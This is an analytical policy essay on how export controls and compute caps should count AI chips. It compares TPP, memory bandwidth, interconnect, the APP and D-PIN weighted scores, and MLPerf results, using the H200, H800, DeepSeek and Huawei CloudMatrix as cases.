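US officials approved far more chips than reached China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies asked to export 3.4 million NVIDIA and AMD chips and that BIS approved more than 879,000. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and include 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

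If all 879,000 chips were H200s, their combined 8-bit speed would be 1.7 times Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's entire 2025 output. Their combined memory bandwidth would equal that of 1.26 million H100s. The 50% ratio would require US sales of at least 1.76 million H200s.

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that there had been "very few" H200 deliveries to China. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries in August, and wrote that most of each buyer's allowance, up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China. By November several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. About 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

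NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to October 25, then stopped shipping them without saying why. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the H100 at $25,000 to $30,000. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 96,000 chips, and the 600,000 stored in Hong Kong would be worth at least $15 billion. NVIDIA may have recorded some sales of the stored chips in other quarters or not at all, or the 600,000 figure may be too high. Either way, Beijing's import policy seems to have held back deliveries more than the US limits did.

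### Three ways to include memory

The US measures apply a second threshold to each chip. A limit on a whole stock of chips could instead set a separate quota for memory, or include memory in each chip's conversion factor.

#### A second threshold

A threshold affects which chips a buyer chooses but doesn't limit how many. Under the GAIN AI Act's tests, a chip counts as advanced if its TPP, density or bandwidth is too high. The H20 is below the TPP and density limits and counts as advanced only because of its bandwidth. A manufacturer could respond with a chip with a TPP of 2,390 and a memory bandwidth of 1,390 GB/s, provided its links are slow enough to stay within the combined bandwidth limit. In memory-bound work, 2.4 of these chips would match one H100. As with the density limit, the buyer pays for more chips but can still reach any total.

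In 2025, the Institute for Progress proposed a bandwidth threshold and, as an alternative, a control on any data-center chip whose package contains high-bandwidth memory that would need a license if sold separately. Officials could reuse existing definitions for the alternative, but the think tank acknowledged that a numerical threshold would be easier to adjust. The alternative would also treat a chip with one stack of such memory the same as a chip with eight.

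#### A separate quota

With separate quotas, an owner's chips must stay below one limit on total TPP and another on total memory bandwidth. The table below sets each limit at the total for 100,000 H100s and shows how many chips of a single type an owner could have. The last column instead divides each chip's TPP and bandwidth by the H100's, averages the two ratios, and applies one limit to the sum of these averages across all chips.

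| Chip | TPP quota only | TPP and bandwidth quotas | Limit on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | 669,000 | 83,800 | 149,000 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 100,000 | 69,800 | 82,200 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 44,000 | 43,500 | 43,700 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 11,300 | 11,300 | 13,700 |

With only a TPP quota, an owner who wanted to generate text would choose H20s and get eight times the memory bandwidth of 100,000 H100s. The bandwidth quota prevents this. It hardly affects the B200, which has almost the same ratio of speed to bandwidth as the H100.

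An owner with only Rubins would reach the TPP quota first and leave about a third of the bandwidth quota unused. To use up both, the owner could combine 10,800 Rubins with 32,100 H20s, training models on the Rubins and generating text on the H20s. Separate quotas therefore give owners a reason to mix chips, but they still cap both total TPP and total bandwidth.

#### A term in the conversion factor

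If memory is part of the conversion factor, each chip still gets a single number, but owners can trade TPP for memory bandwidth. Under the average, an H20 counts as 0.67 H100s and a Rubin as 7.3. An owner who chose only H20s would have the memory bandwidth of 178,000 H100s, and one who chose only Rubins would have the TPP of 121,000. The limit therefore no longer guarantees a maximum for either quantity. Different weights would change which chips give owners the most extra TPP or bandwidth, but as long as both quantities count, some chips will let owners exceed the intended amount of one.

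Counting each chip by the higher of its two ratios would prevent this. The H20 would count as 1.19 H100s because of its memory bandwidth, and the Rubin as 8.8 because of its TPP. The total for the stock would then be at least as high as both its TPP and its bandwidth measured in H100s. This method is stricter than separate quotas, since the mixture of Rubins and H20s above would count as 133,500 H100s and exceed a limit of 100,000. The TPP rule is similar in that exporters must use the bit width that gives a chip its highest TPP.

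Multiplying TPP by memory bandwidth would be a mistake. If a manufacturer split a chip into ten equal parts, each part would have a tenth of the TPP and a tenth of the bandwidth, so its product would be a hundredth of the original chip's. The ten parts together would count as only a tenth of the original chip.

### Capacity or bandwidth?

Memory capacity can matter more than bandwidth when a model barely fits on a chip. After loading a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights, an H100 has 10 GB left for conversations, an H20 has 26 GB and an H200 has 71 GB. The table below assumes that each conversation takes up 1 GB and gives the maximum output under the roofline model for a chip on its own and for a chip in a server of eight that share one copy of the weights.

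| Chip | Conversations on one chip | Tokens per second, one chip | Tokens per second per chip, server of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | 26 | 1,080 | 2,110 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 10 | 420 | 2,980 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 71 | 2,420 | 4,500 |

*Assumes no delays from the links between chips.*

A single H200 produces almost six times as much text as a single H100, though it has only 1.4 times the bandwidth. In a server of eight chips, the weights take up less than 9 GB per chip, and the H200 produces only 1.5 times as much text as the H100. The H20 falls behind the H100 in a server of eight, because its memory can hold so many conversations that its arithmetic speed limits its output.

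A limit on capacity would be easier to work around than a limit on bandwidth, since owners can make up for small memories by splitting models across chips. Khan and colleagues also chose bandwidth when they compared the H200 with Blackwell chips. They expect capacity to be less of a bottleneck for the H200 than for Blackwell, which has less memory relative to its speed.

A limit on memory capacity must also specify which memory counts. Connecting 1,000 GB of ordinary server memory to an H100 at 100 GB/s would multiply its capacity more than 13 times but increase its bandwidth by only 3%. A limit on all memory would therefore mostly count cheap, slow memory, but if the limit covered only high-bandwidth memory, manufacturers could look for substitutes. A limit on total DRAM bandwidth doesn't have to distinguish between types of memory, because slow memory adds little to the total.

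Bandwidth is therefore the better quantity to limit, though inspectors should also record capacity, as the January 2026 rule requires. A fixed bandwidth limit would still become looser as developers store weights in fewer bits. Khan and colleagues point out that an H200 can store weights at 4 bits and calculate at 8, which halves the data it has to read and can nearly double the output of the same stock of chips on memory-bound work.

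## Adding interconnect to the count

TPP and the H100-equivalent also leave out the speed of the links between chips. NVIDIA's H800, a version of the H100 made for China, has the same TPP as the H100 but less than half its link speed. Whether the slower links make it a worse chip depends on how much data they must carry, which depends on the size of the model and how the developer divides it among the chips.

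### Why chips wait for each other

The largest models do not fit on one chip, or even in one server. At 8 bits per weight, DeepSeek-R1 takes 671 GB, slightly more than the 640 GB of memory in a server with eight H100s. Developers split such a model across many chips, which must repeatedly combine their partial results. If the links are slow, the arithmetic circuits sit idle while data moves between chips.

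NVIDIA calls its fast links within a server or rack NVLink. An H100 has 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, or 450 GB/s in each direction. Between servers, data travels over a network such as InfiniBand, often through one connection per chip, which carries 50 GB/s in each direction. With that setup, an H100 can send data nine times as fast to a chip in its own server as to a chip in another server.

Suppose eight H100s share the work of one block of a language model. The block takes in 8,192 tokens, each represented by 8,192 numbers. It multiplies this 8,192 × 8,192 matrix by an 8,192 × 32,768 matrix, then multiplies the result by a 32,768 × 8,192 matrix. This takes 8.8 trillion operations, or 1.1 trillion per chip, and a chip running at its peak 16-bit speed finishes its share in 1.1 milliseconds.

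Each chip then holds a partial version of the whole output, which is 134 MB at 16 bits. The chips have to add up the eight versions and give every chip the total. With the usual method, each chip sends 1.75 times the size of the output, or 235 MB.

| Link | Speed in each direction (GB/s) | Computing (ms) | Exchanging (ms) | Time spent computing, no overlap | Time spent computing, full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
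| H100 NVLink | 450 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 68% | 100% |
| H800 NVLink | 200 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 49% | 95% |
| InfiniBand | 50 | 1.1 | 4.7 | 19% | 24% |

*Assumes that chips and links run at their full advertised speeds.*

"Overlap" means the chips work on one batch while exchanging the results of another. It can hide almost all of the delay from the exchange on an H800, but not on InfiniBand, where the exchange takes four times as long as the arithmetic.

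This way of splitting every multiplication is called tensor parallelism, and it needs more communication than the alternatives. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds several complete layers and passes only its final output to the next chip. In data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes different text, and the groups combine their changes to the weights once per training step. Developers usually keep tensor parallelism within a server and use the other two methods across the network.

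### The 600 GB/s test

The first US controls on AI chips took interconnect into account. The October 2022 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 in "bits × TOPS", the forerunner of TPP, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more.

The second figure was the total transfer rate over all the chip's inputs and outputs, in both directions. It excluded transfers to working memory, because counting them would have put almost any AI chip over the threshold. The rule also covered chips that "are programmable to have" the listed transfer rate, so a manufacturer could not avoid it by selling a chip with fast links and slowing them down in software that the buyer could change.

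NVIDIA's A100 met both conditions, with an NVLink bandwidth of exactly 600 GB/s. According to Fortune (2023), the controls put hundreds of millions of dollars of the company's revenue at risk. NVIDIA responded with the A800, which has the A100's processing speed but exchanges only 400 GB/s with other chips, according to a Chinese distributor's specifications reported by The Express Tribune. An NVIDIA spokesperson told Reuters that the chip met the government's "clear test" and could not be programmed to exceed the limit. By early November 2022, a month after the rule came out, at least two major Chinese server makers were offering the A800 on their websites, Euronews (2022) reported.

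NVIDIA did the same with its next generation. The H800 has 400 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, compared with the H100's 900 GB/s. Adding the 128 GB/s connection to the server's main processor brings the H800's total to 528 GB/s, still below the limit. Its processing score is more than three times the threshold, but the rule did not limit the processing speed of chips with slow links. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were soon using the H800, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*.

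In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the link test with the performance density test. In its press release, BIS cited public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of how the old rule had affected national security. It had found that some chips outside the old rule were nearly as good for training as those the rule covered. BIS did not name these chips or give any measurements, but the A800 and H800 fit the description. The new rule covered both because of their TPP alone, regardless of link speed.

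The text of the new rule contradicts itself on the link test. A commenter had asked exactly how to calculate the "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate", and the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it was retaining the parameter. But the new thresholds use only TPP and performance density, and the press release says that interconnect bandwidth was removed. Regulators soon used link speed again, in the license requirement that stopped H20 sales in April 2025.

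### What slower links cost DeepSeek

The best public evidence on the H800 comes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company worked around the chip's slower links.

DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training because the reduced NVLink bandwidth made it inefficient. It used pipeline parallelism instead and overlapped most of the communication with computation. Each server also had eight InfiniBand connections, one per chip, to make up for some of the lost bandwidth.

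DeepSeek even adapted the model to the hardware. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so many of its weights belong to separate subnetworks, called experts. A layer has 256 experts to choose from, and each token goes to only eight. If these were on eight different servers, the token would have to cross the slow network eight times. DeepSeek therefore put 32 of the layer's experts on each server and limited each token to experts on at most four servers. The token crosses the network once for each server, and NVLink then carries it to the right chips inside.

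With these measures, the H800s averaged 432 TFLOP/s, or 43.7% of their peak 16-bit speed. That percentage somewhat overstates how fully the chips were used, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, where the chip's peak is twice as high.

Zhao and colleagues report no comparable run on H100s, so the loss from the slower links can only be roughly estimated from their figures. A training step took 19.9 seconds, including 2.1 seconds in which chips waited for work from other stages of the pipeline. Up to 20 of each chip's 132 processor cores also handled communication instead of arithmetic. If faster links had eliminated the waiting and freed those cores for arithmetic, training would have been about 30% faster. H100s would probably have gained less, since they would have used the same network between servers and still needed a pipeline.

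This estimate leaves out the engineering work and any harm to the model from restricting its choice of experts. Still, cutting the H800's NVLink bandwidth by 56% apparently reduced a skilled developer's training speed by much less than that. BIS was probably right that the 2022 test let through chips that were nearly as useful as the ones it blocked.

The number of chips may have limited DeepSeek more than the links between them did. Its network design could connect 16,384 GPUs, but the company installed just over 2,000 because of what Zhao and colleagues call "policy and regulatory constraints".

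### Links belong to the system

A chip's data sheet gives the speed of its links but not how many other chips it can reach at that speed. In an ordinary H100 server, each chip has fast links to seven others. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack connects 72 Blackwell chips, and each can send 900 GB/s to the rest.

Zhao and colleagues calculated what this could mean for DeepSeek-V3. They assume that each chip holds one expert per layer and handles 32 tokens at a time, and that arithmetic never causes a delay. Each token goes to nine experts, the eight chosen ones and one that all tokens use. A token consists of about 7,000 numbers, which take up one byte each on the way to the experts and two on the way back. The exchange therefore comes to:

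32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 numbers × 3 bytes = 6 MB

This takes 121 microseconds over InfiniBand at 50 GB/s. The chips alternate between two batches, so each of the model's 61 layers takes 242 microseconds and a token takes 14.8 milliseconds. That limits each conversation to about 67 tokens per second. At the NVL72's 900 GB/s, the same calculation gives 0.82 milliseconds per token, or about 1,200 tokens per second.

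A real rack would not reach 1,200, because arithmetic and memory would become the bottleneck long before that. But the 18-fold difference between the two ceilings comes entirely from the links, and no unit based on processing speed would reflect any of it.

#### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei has used the links between chips to make up for slower chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 system, described in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), connects 384 Ascend 910Cs, each with about three-quarters of an H100's 8-bit speed. The chips fill 12 racks, in 48 servers of eight, and four more racks hold only switches. Huawei reports that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server, and that communication between servers adds less than a microsecond of delay. The whole system therefore behaves much like one large server.

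| System | Chips joined by fast links | H100e per chip | H100e in total | Power (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H100s | 8 | 1 | 8 | about 12 |
| NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 2.53 | 182 | about 150 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.76 | 292 | about 580 |

*H100e by 8-bit speed. The power figures are rough and come from Epoch AI's estimates for whole data centers, including Horinger for the Huawei chips.*

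Linking more chips does not make them more efficient. CloudMatrix has 1.6 times the processing speed of the NVL72 rack, but needs more than five times as many chips and almost four times as much power.

Zuo and colleagues tested 256 of the 384 chips with DeepSeek-R1, using 96 to read prompts and 160 to write answers. The 160 chips contain 320 dies, enough to put each expert on its own die. The next table compares the results with published figures for the H800 and for the H100 running SGLang, an open-source program.

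| Task | Ascend 910C (tokens/s per chip) | H100 (tokens/s per chip) | H800 (tokens/s per chip) | 910C relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts | 5,655 | 6,288 | 4,026–7,839 | 0.90 |
| Writing answers | 1,943 | 2,172 | 1,850–2,325 | 0.89 |

*The lower H800 figures come from DeepSeek's live service and the higher ones from its test runs.*

The paper's abstract gives a higher speed for reading prompts, 6,688 tokens per second, but this is a projection that assumes the work is split perfectly evenly among the experts.

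By 8-bit speed, a 910C counts as 0.76 H100e, so a count in H100e underrates it by about 15% for both of these jobs. The links probably explain part of the difference, but it is unclear how much, because the two systems ran different software and the H100s handled larger batches when writing answers. Writing answers also depends heavily on memory bandwidth, and Huawei had a strong incentive to tune its own system carefully.

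### Training over slow and distant links

Developers can also train a model on chips in different cities if the chips exchange data less often. Suppose DeepSeek had put half of its H800s in one city and half in another, connected at 100 gigabits per second, or 12.5 GB/s. In ordinary data parallelism, each half would send the other its changes to all 671 billion weights after every step. At 16 bits per weight, that is 1,342 GB, which would take 107 seconds to send. The computation for each step takes 19.9 seconds, so the chips would be computing just 16% of the time.

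If the two halves trained separately for 100 steps before each exchange, the chips would compute 95% of the time. But the two copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the combined model may learn less from each step.

Experiments with smaller models suggest that this loss can be slight. In 2024, the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. The sites exchanged updates once every 100 steps and sent each number in 8 bits instead of 32, which cut the traffic by a factor of 400. The chips spent 83% of their time computing, compared with 96% when all the sites were in the United States. Google researchers reported in 2025 that models with up to 10 billion weights, trained with similarly rare exchanges, performed about as well as models trained the ordinary way.

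Ten billion weights is only about 1.5% of the size of DeepSeek-V3, so these results do not show whether the method works for the largest models. The method also does not reduce the need for fast links inside each site. Every site must hold a complete copy of the model, and training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a server with eight H100s could train a model with at most 40 billion weights. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would need at least 134 H100s at every site, with links fast enough for the chips to work as one cluster.

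### Should the unit include links?

The argument for counting interconnect is that an owner under a TPP cap could replace scattered servers with tightly linked racks of the same total TPP, and so train larger models and get faster answers from them.

But links are hard to count in a useful way. A threshold for each chip, as in the 2022 rule, leads to chips like the H800, which was designed to stay below it. Adding up the link bandwidth of all the chips in a stock would give a total to cap, but that total wouldn't reflect how many chips are linked together. The 72 chips in an NVL72 have a combined 64,800 GB/s in each direction. If NVIDIA wired the same chips as nine separate groups of eight, the total would be the same, although a model too large for eight chips would run much more slowly.

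Regulators could also discount a chip's TPP if its links are slow, but the discount is hard to choose. An H800 is worth exactly one H100 for a model that fits on a single chip. In the example of eight chips sharing one block, it is worth 0.72 H100s without overlap and 0.95 with full overlap. DeepSeek avoided this way of splitting the work altogether, so even 0.95 may be too low for a developer who can redesign the model. Any fixed discount would also become outdated as methods for training over slow links improved.

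A count that includes interconnect would also be harder to check. A chip's TPP stays the same wherever it is, but owners can add switches and cables after an inspection, or connect two buildings that inspectors had counted separately.

It therefore makes more sense to leave links out of the chip's rating and cover them in rules about which chips an owner may connect, as some legal and proposed limits on clusters do. The rating then measures how much arithmetic a stock of chips could do, and the cluster rule limits how much of that stock can work on one job.

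Without such a rule, a count in TPP or H100e overstates how useful scattered chips are for training large models and understates how useful tightly linked ones are. One NVL72 rack, 23 servers of eight H100s, and 182 single H100s in separate offices all count as roughly 182 H100e. The three are about equally useful for reading prompts with a 70-billion-parameter model that fits on one H100 at 8 bits. The rack could run DeepSeek-R1 entirely over its fast links, while the servers would have to send part of the traffic over their network and the chips in the offices could hardly run it.

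## Weighted scores and measured performance

A peak rating leaves out memory, links and software. To reflect them in one number, a regulator could combine several specifications in a weighted formula or time the chips on a real job. US export officials have rated whole computers with a simple weighted formula since 2006.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

The formula, called Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), adds up all the processors in a computer:

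APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is a processor's peak speed in trillions of floating-point additions and multiplications per second, counting only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT).

A vector processor applies a single instruction to a long row of numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) requires one to have at least two vector units and eight registers of 64 numbers each. The short vector instructions in ordinary processors of the time fell well below this.

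The weights correct for how much of its peak speed each type of machine reached in practice. BIS based the 0.9 weight for vector supercomputers on the share of peak speed they achieved on the programs it cared about. The 0.3 weight for other machines was a rough approximation, since they performed about a third as well as vector supercomputers with the same peak speed.

The table below uses three systems from the guide, each with 1,024 processors. (The guide counts every core as a processor.)

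| System | Peak 64-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | Weight | Network | APP (WT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster of AMD Opteron servers | 5.3 | 0.3 | Ethernet | 0.006 |
| Cray XT3, with equally fast Opterons | 5.3 | 0.3 | Proprietary | 1.6 |
| Cray X1E, with vector processors | 18.5 | 0.9 | Proprietary | 16.6 |

The XT3 has over 250 times the APP of the Ethernet cluster, although both have the same peak speed. The exporter adds up all the processors on a proprietary network, but counts only the fastest single server on an industry-standard network such as Ethernet or InfiniBand. The export threshold in 2006 was 0.75 WT. The XT3 was at twice that limit, while the cluster was below 1% of it and would have stayed there however many servers the buyer added. BIS accepted this partly because China already had fast clusters of ordinary servers.

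The same rule would not work for AI. DeepSeek connected its 2,048 H800s with InfiniBand, so the whole cluster would count as a single server of eight chips. TPP avoids this problem because it rates each chip separately, whatever network the chip is on.

APP also depends on how officials classify a processor. An H100 reaches 67 TFLOP/s at 64 bits, so its APP is 20 WT at the lower weight and 60 WT at the higher one.

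#### Why BIS dropped the older measure

From 1991 to 2006, exporters had to calculate Composite Theoretical Performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The metric gave credit for operations on short numbers, which inflated the ratings of cheap processors, and by the end it no longer ranked computers correctly. It had also become hard to calculate, because some ratings required confidential design details, and even then experts could disagree on the rating.

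Officials had been considering alternatives to the existing formula since 1999, from counting processors to including memory or interconnect bandwidth. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, each was either hard to define or required more confidential data than the existing formula. The United States and Japan proposed APP instead. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate their export controls, adopted it unanimously in December 2005.

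Changing the unit meant BIS also had to convert its other thresholds. For each one, it found a chip at the old limit, rated it with the new formula and rounded up. The chip for a limit of 6 MTOPS was roughly Intel's 386, which gave a new limit of 0.00001 WT. A treaty that moved from one unit of AI computing to another could use the same method, but the result would depend on which chip the negotiators picked.

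APP is still used for computers. AMD (2026) rates its EPYC 9965 server processor at 5.391 WT, seven times the 2006 limit for a whole supercomputer. AMD's list also seems to contain mistakes. It rates the EPYC 7702 at 1.03 WT but the 7702P, the version for single-processor servers, at only 0.76 WT, while most other such pairs on the list have identical ratings. Such errors are easy to find because anyone can recalculate a peak rating from published specifications.

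### The D-PIN SCU

Li and colleagues proposed a much broader weighted score in October 2026, the D-PIN SCU (standardized compute unit). It compares five specifications with those of the H100:

score = 0.35 × speed + 0.20 × memory capacity + 0.25 × memory bandwidth + 0.15 × interconnect bandwidth + 0.05 × energy efficiency

Each term is a ratio of the chip's value to the H100's, so the H100 scores exactly 1. Speed is the chip's peak dense 16-bit throughput, and energy efficiency is that speed divided by the chip's maximum power.

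An H20 has 15% of the H100's speed, 1.2 times its memory capacity, 1.19 times its memory bandwidth, the same interconnect bandwidth and 26% of its energy efficiency. Its score is:

0.052 + 0.240 + 0.299 + 0.150 + 0.013 = 0.75

By TPP, an H20 counts as 0.15 H100s, and its weighted score is five times as high. Arithmetic speed contributes almost nothing to that score. An H20 with no arithmetic circuits would still score 0.69, even though it could not compute anything.

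To score a server, Li and colleagues add up the scores of its chips and multiply the sum by a factor for the links between them. This factor starts at 0.95 for eight fully connected chips and at 0.50 for chips linked over the public internet. Further corrections reduce the total when chips overheat, develop faults or are busy with other work. These corrections suit a company that sells computing by the hour, but if a cap used them, an owner could lower the count by keeping the chips busy.

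#### Where the weights come from

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the five weights rest on industry experience and that outsiders cannot reproduce them. They propose to measure how fast each type of chip runs a set of jobs, then choose the weights that bring the scores closest to those measurements. They have not yet done this with a full set of data.

Calibration would be difficult even with good data. Speed and memory bandwidth tend to rise together from one generation to the next, so many pairs of weights would fit the measurements about equally well. Someone also has to decide how much each job counts in the calibration. A government that wanted a lower score for its own chips could argue about the mix of jobs just as easily as about the weights.

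For now, the company rates some chips by in-house tests and others by the formula. AMD's MI300X scores 1.55 by the formula but only 0.89 in the tests. The MI308X has the same memory and links but less than a fifth of the speed. The company has not tested it, so it uses the formula's score of 1.12. As a result, eight MI308Xs count for more than eight of the faster MI300Xs in the company's total for its Shanghai site.

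#### How much the formula matters

The next table rates the H20 with four sets of weights. It also shows the result of raising each of the five ratios to the power of its weight and multiplying them, instead of adding the weighted ratios.

| Weights (speed, capacity, bandwidth, interconnect, efficiency) | Adding | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.20, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05 (Li and colleagues) | 0.75 | 0.52 |
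| 0.20 each | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 0.80 for speed, 0.05 for each of the others | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.50, 0.15, 0.05 | 1.02 | 0.88 |

*The H100 scores 1 in every case.*

An H20 can therefore count as anything from a fifth of an H100 to slightly more than one. Multiplying gives lower scores because one very weak specification pulls down the whole result. That seems right for a chip with lots of memory but very little computing power. However, a chip that used only on-chip memory, with no separate DRAM, would also score zero, because its memory bandwidth would be zero by the usual definition.

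The energy term causes a different problem because efficiency is a ratio, which stays the same when a manufacturer splits a chip into smaller ones. Ten chips, each with a tenth of an H100's speed, memory, links and power, would score 0.145 each and 1.45 together, while one H100 scores 1. Dropping the energy term and rescaling the other weights would fix this.

A weighted score can change depending on whether a specification is given in gigabytes or terabytes. Li and colleagues describe a formula from Kohlenberg's *A Compute Commodity Clearinghouse* (2026) that adds up a chip's weighted raw specifications, then compares the total with the H100's. The weights are 0.50 for speed in TFLOP/s, 0.10 for the speed of the main processor, and 0.20 each for memory in GB and memory bandwidth in GB/s. The H100's total is 1,192.5, of which 670 comes from bandwidth and only 16 from memory capacity, although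 the two have the same weight. With the same main processor, an H20 scores 0.76 relative to the H100. If bandwidth were measured in TB/s, it would score 0.20.

### What MLPerf tests

A benchmark times a complete job, so nobody has to choose weights. The best-known set for AI is MLPerf, from the industry consortium MLCommons. Its training tests measure how long a system takes to train a given model to a target quality, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. Its inference tests measure how much output a trained model produces, either with all the requests supplied at the start or with a limit on how long users wait. The companies that build or rent out the systems run the tests and submit the results.

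Results for the newest chips allow a check on the conversion factors that regulators and analysts use:

- The B300 was over 4 times as fast as the H100's generation at training a model with 405 billion weights, and nearly 5 times as fast at fine-tuning a smaller one, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra Sweeps MLPerf Training*.
- NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* puts the B300 at up to 1.6 times the speed of the B200 in the June 2026 training round.
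- Rubin was up to twice as fast per chip as the B300 in the November round, as reported by Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*.
- In September's inference round, Rubin was 95% faster than the B300, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026).

| Comparison | 8-bit speed | TPP | D-PIN SCU | MLPerf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 / H100 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 2.4 | over 4 to nearly 5 |
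| B300 / B200 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 | up to 1.6 |
| Rubin / B300 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.7 | up to 2 |

*Speeds and TPP are for chips in racks. The D-PIN column applies the formula to the specifications of Blackwell chips on eight-chip boards. Rubin's power is an assumption, but it barely affects the ratio.*

TPP comes closest to the measured ratio in the first two rows. In the third, TPP is about as far above the measured ratio as the D-PIN score is below it. The 8-bit speed that Epoch AI uses shows no lead for the B300 over the B200 and greatly overstates Rubin's lead over the B300. This is probably because NVIDIA ran much of the training in its 4-bit format, which determines the TPP of both the B300 and Rubin. For a developer who trains at 8 bits, the B300 would probably be little faster than the B200.

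The D-PIN score includes memory and links, but it still understates the B300's lead over both older chips because it counts computing speed only at 16 bits, where the newest chips have improved least.

These comparisons are favorable because NVIDIA chose which ones to publish and "up to" refers to the best result. They also cover only a few jobs, which NVIDIA's engineers had tuned carefully. Their agreement with TPP is still encouraging, given that TPP takes a minute to calculate.

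### How results depend on the test

Rankings can change from one test to the next. In the June training round, AMD's MI355X was within 5 to 6% of the B200 on the main language models, according to Digital Applied's *MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026). In the September inference round, AMD's chips beat the B200 on Llama 2, an older model with 70 billion weights, while NVIDIA's B300 led on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B. AMD also came first on DeepSeek-R1, but that ranking is a poor guide to the individual chips because AMD used a cluster of 512 and NVIDIA's largest cluster had 288.

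The number of chips also affects speed per chip. In June, NVIDIA trained the DeepSeek-V3 test model in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 B300s. In November, 1,024 Rubins took 4.14 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Vera Rubin Completes DeepSeek-V3 Training Benchmark in 4.14 Minutes* (2026). That is about 16,500 chip-minutes for the B300s and 4,200 for the Rubins, which makes a Rubin look 3.9 times as fast. In NVIDIA's own comparisons, it is at most twice as fast. Much of the difference probably arises because 8,192 chips spend more of such a short run waiting for each other. Speed per chip fell little when NVIDIA increased the number of Rubins from 256 to 1,024, with a scaling efficiency of about 97%.

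A newer test, MLPerf Endpoints, produces far larger gaps. It has AI agents carry out coding and office tasks, and checks that they complete them correctly. Koparkar gives a provisional result for Kimi K3, a large open model, with both systems producing at least 50 tokens per second for each user:

| | Rubin | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32 | 48 |
| Simultaneous requests | 1,024 | 48 |
| Total tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
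| Tokens per second per chip | 1,294 | 46 |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |

Rubin produced 28 times as much text per chip as the B300 and 11 times as much per kilowatt, which is the comparison NVIDIA advertises. Its TPP and memory bandwidth are each less than three times the B300's. The minimum speed for each user probably explains part of the gap. A system that can barely reach 50 tokens per second has to serve very few users at once, so its total output falls sharply. A lower minimum might have allowed the B300s to serve many more users. Differences in software may explain much of the rest.

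If a treaty converted chips by their benchmark results, one Rubin could therefore count as 2 B300s or as 28, depending on the test.

### Shares of peak speed

Chips in real use run well below their peak ratings. DeepSeek's H800s averaged 43.7% of their 16-bit peak during training, or 22% of their 8-bit peak. DeepSeek trained with both 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, so the share of their capacity that the chips used lies between those two figures.

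The shares are lower when a finished model is running. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token, which takes roughly 74 billion operations. At the speeds that Zuo and colleagues compared, an H100 reached about 24% of its 8-bit peak when reading prompts and 8% when writing answers. Huawei's Ascend 910C reached about 28% and 10%. (These estimates leave out the operations that relate each token to the earlier text, so the real shares are somewhat higher.)

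Peak ratings compare chips accurately as long as every chip reaches the same share of its peak, even if that share is low. If every chip reached 40%, the ratios between them would be the same as at 100%. In this example the shares differ by less than a fifth for the same task, but they can differ much more between chips with unequal memory. An H20 generating text for one conversation can use a far larger share of its small peak than an H100 can.

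"Utilization" can also mean the share of capacity that jobs occupy. Li and colleagues use it this way when they report that their GPUs were 78% utilized. A chip can be occupied all day and still perform only a tenth of the operations it could.

### Which measure suits a limit

Benchmarks are closest to what a limit is meant to control, but they are poorly suited to a legal count because software alone can change the result. HardverFokusz.hu reports that NVIDIA's software improvements made inference up to 1.6 times as fast between two rounds of MLPerf. An owner exactly at a limit based on measured speed could go 60% over it without buying a chip, and would then have to switch some chips off or ignore the improvement.

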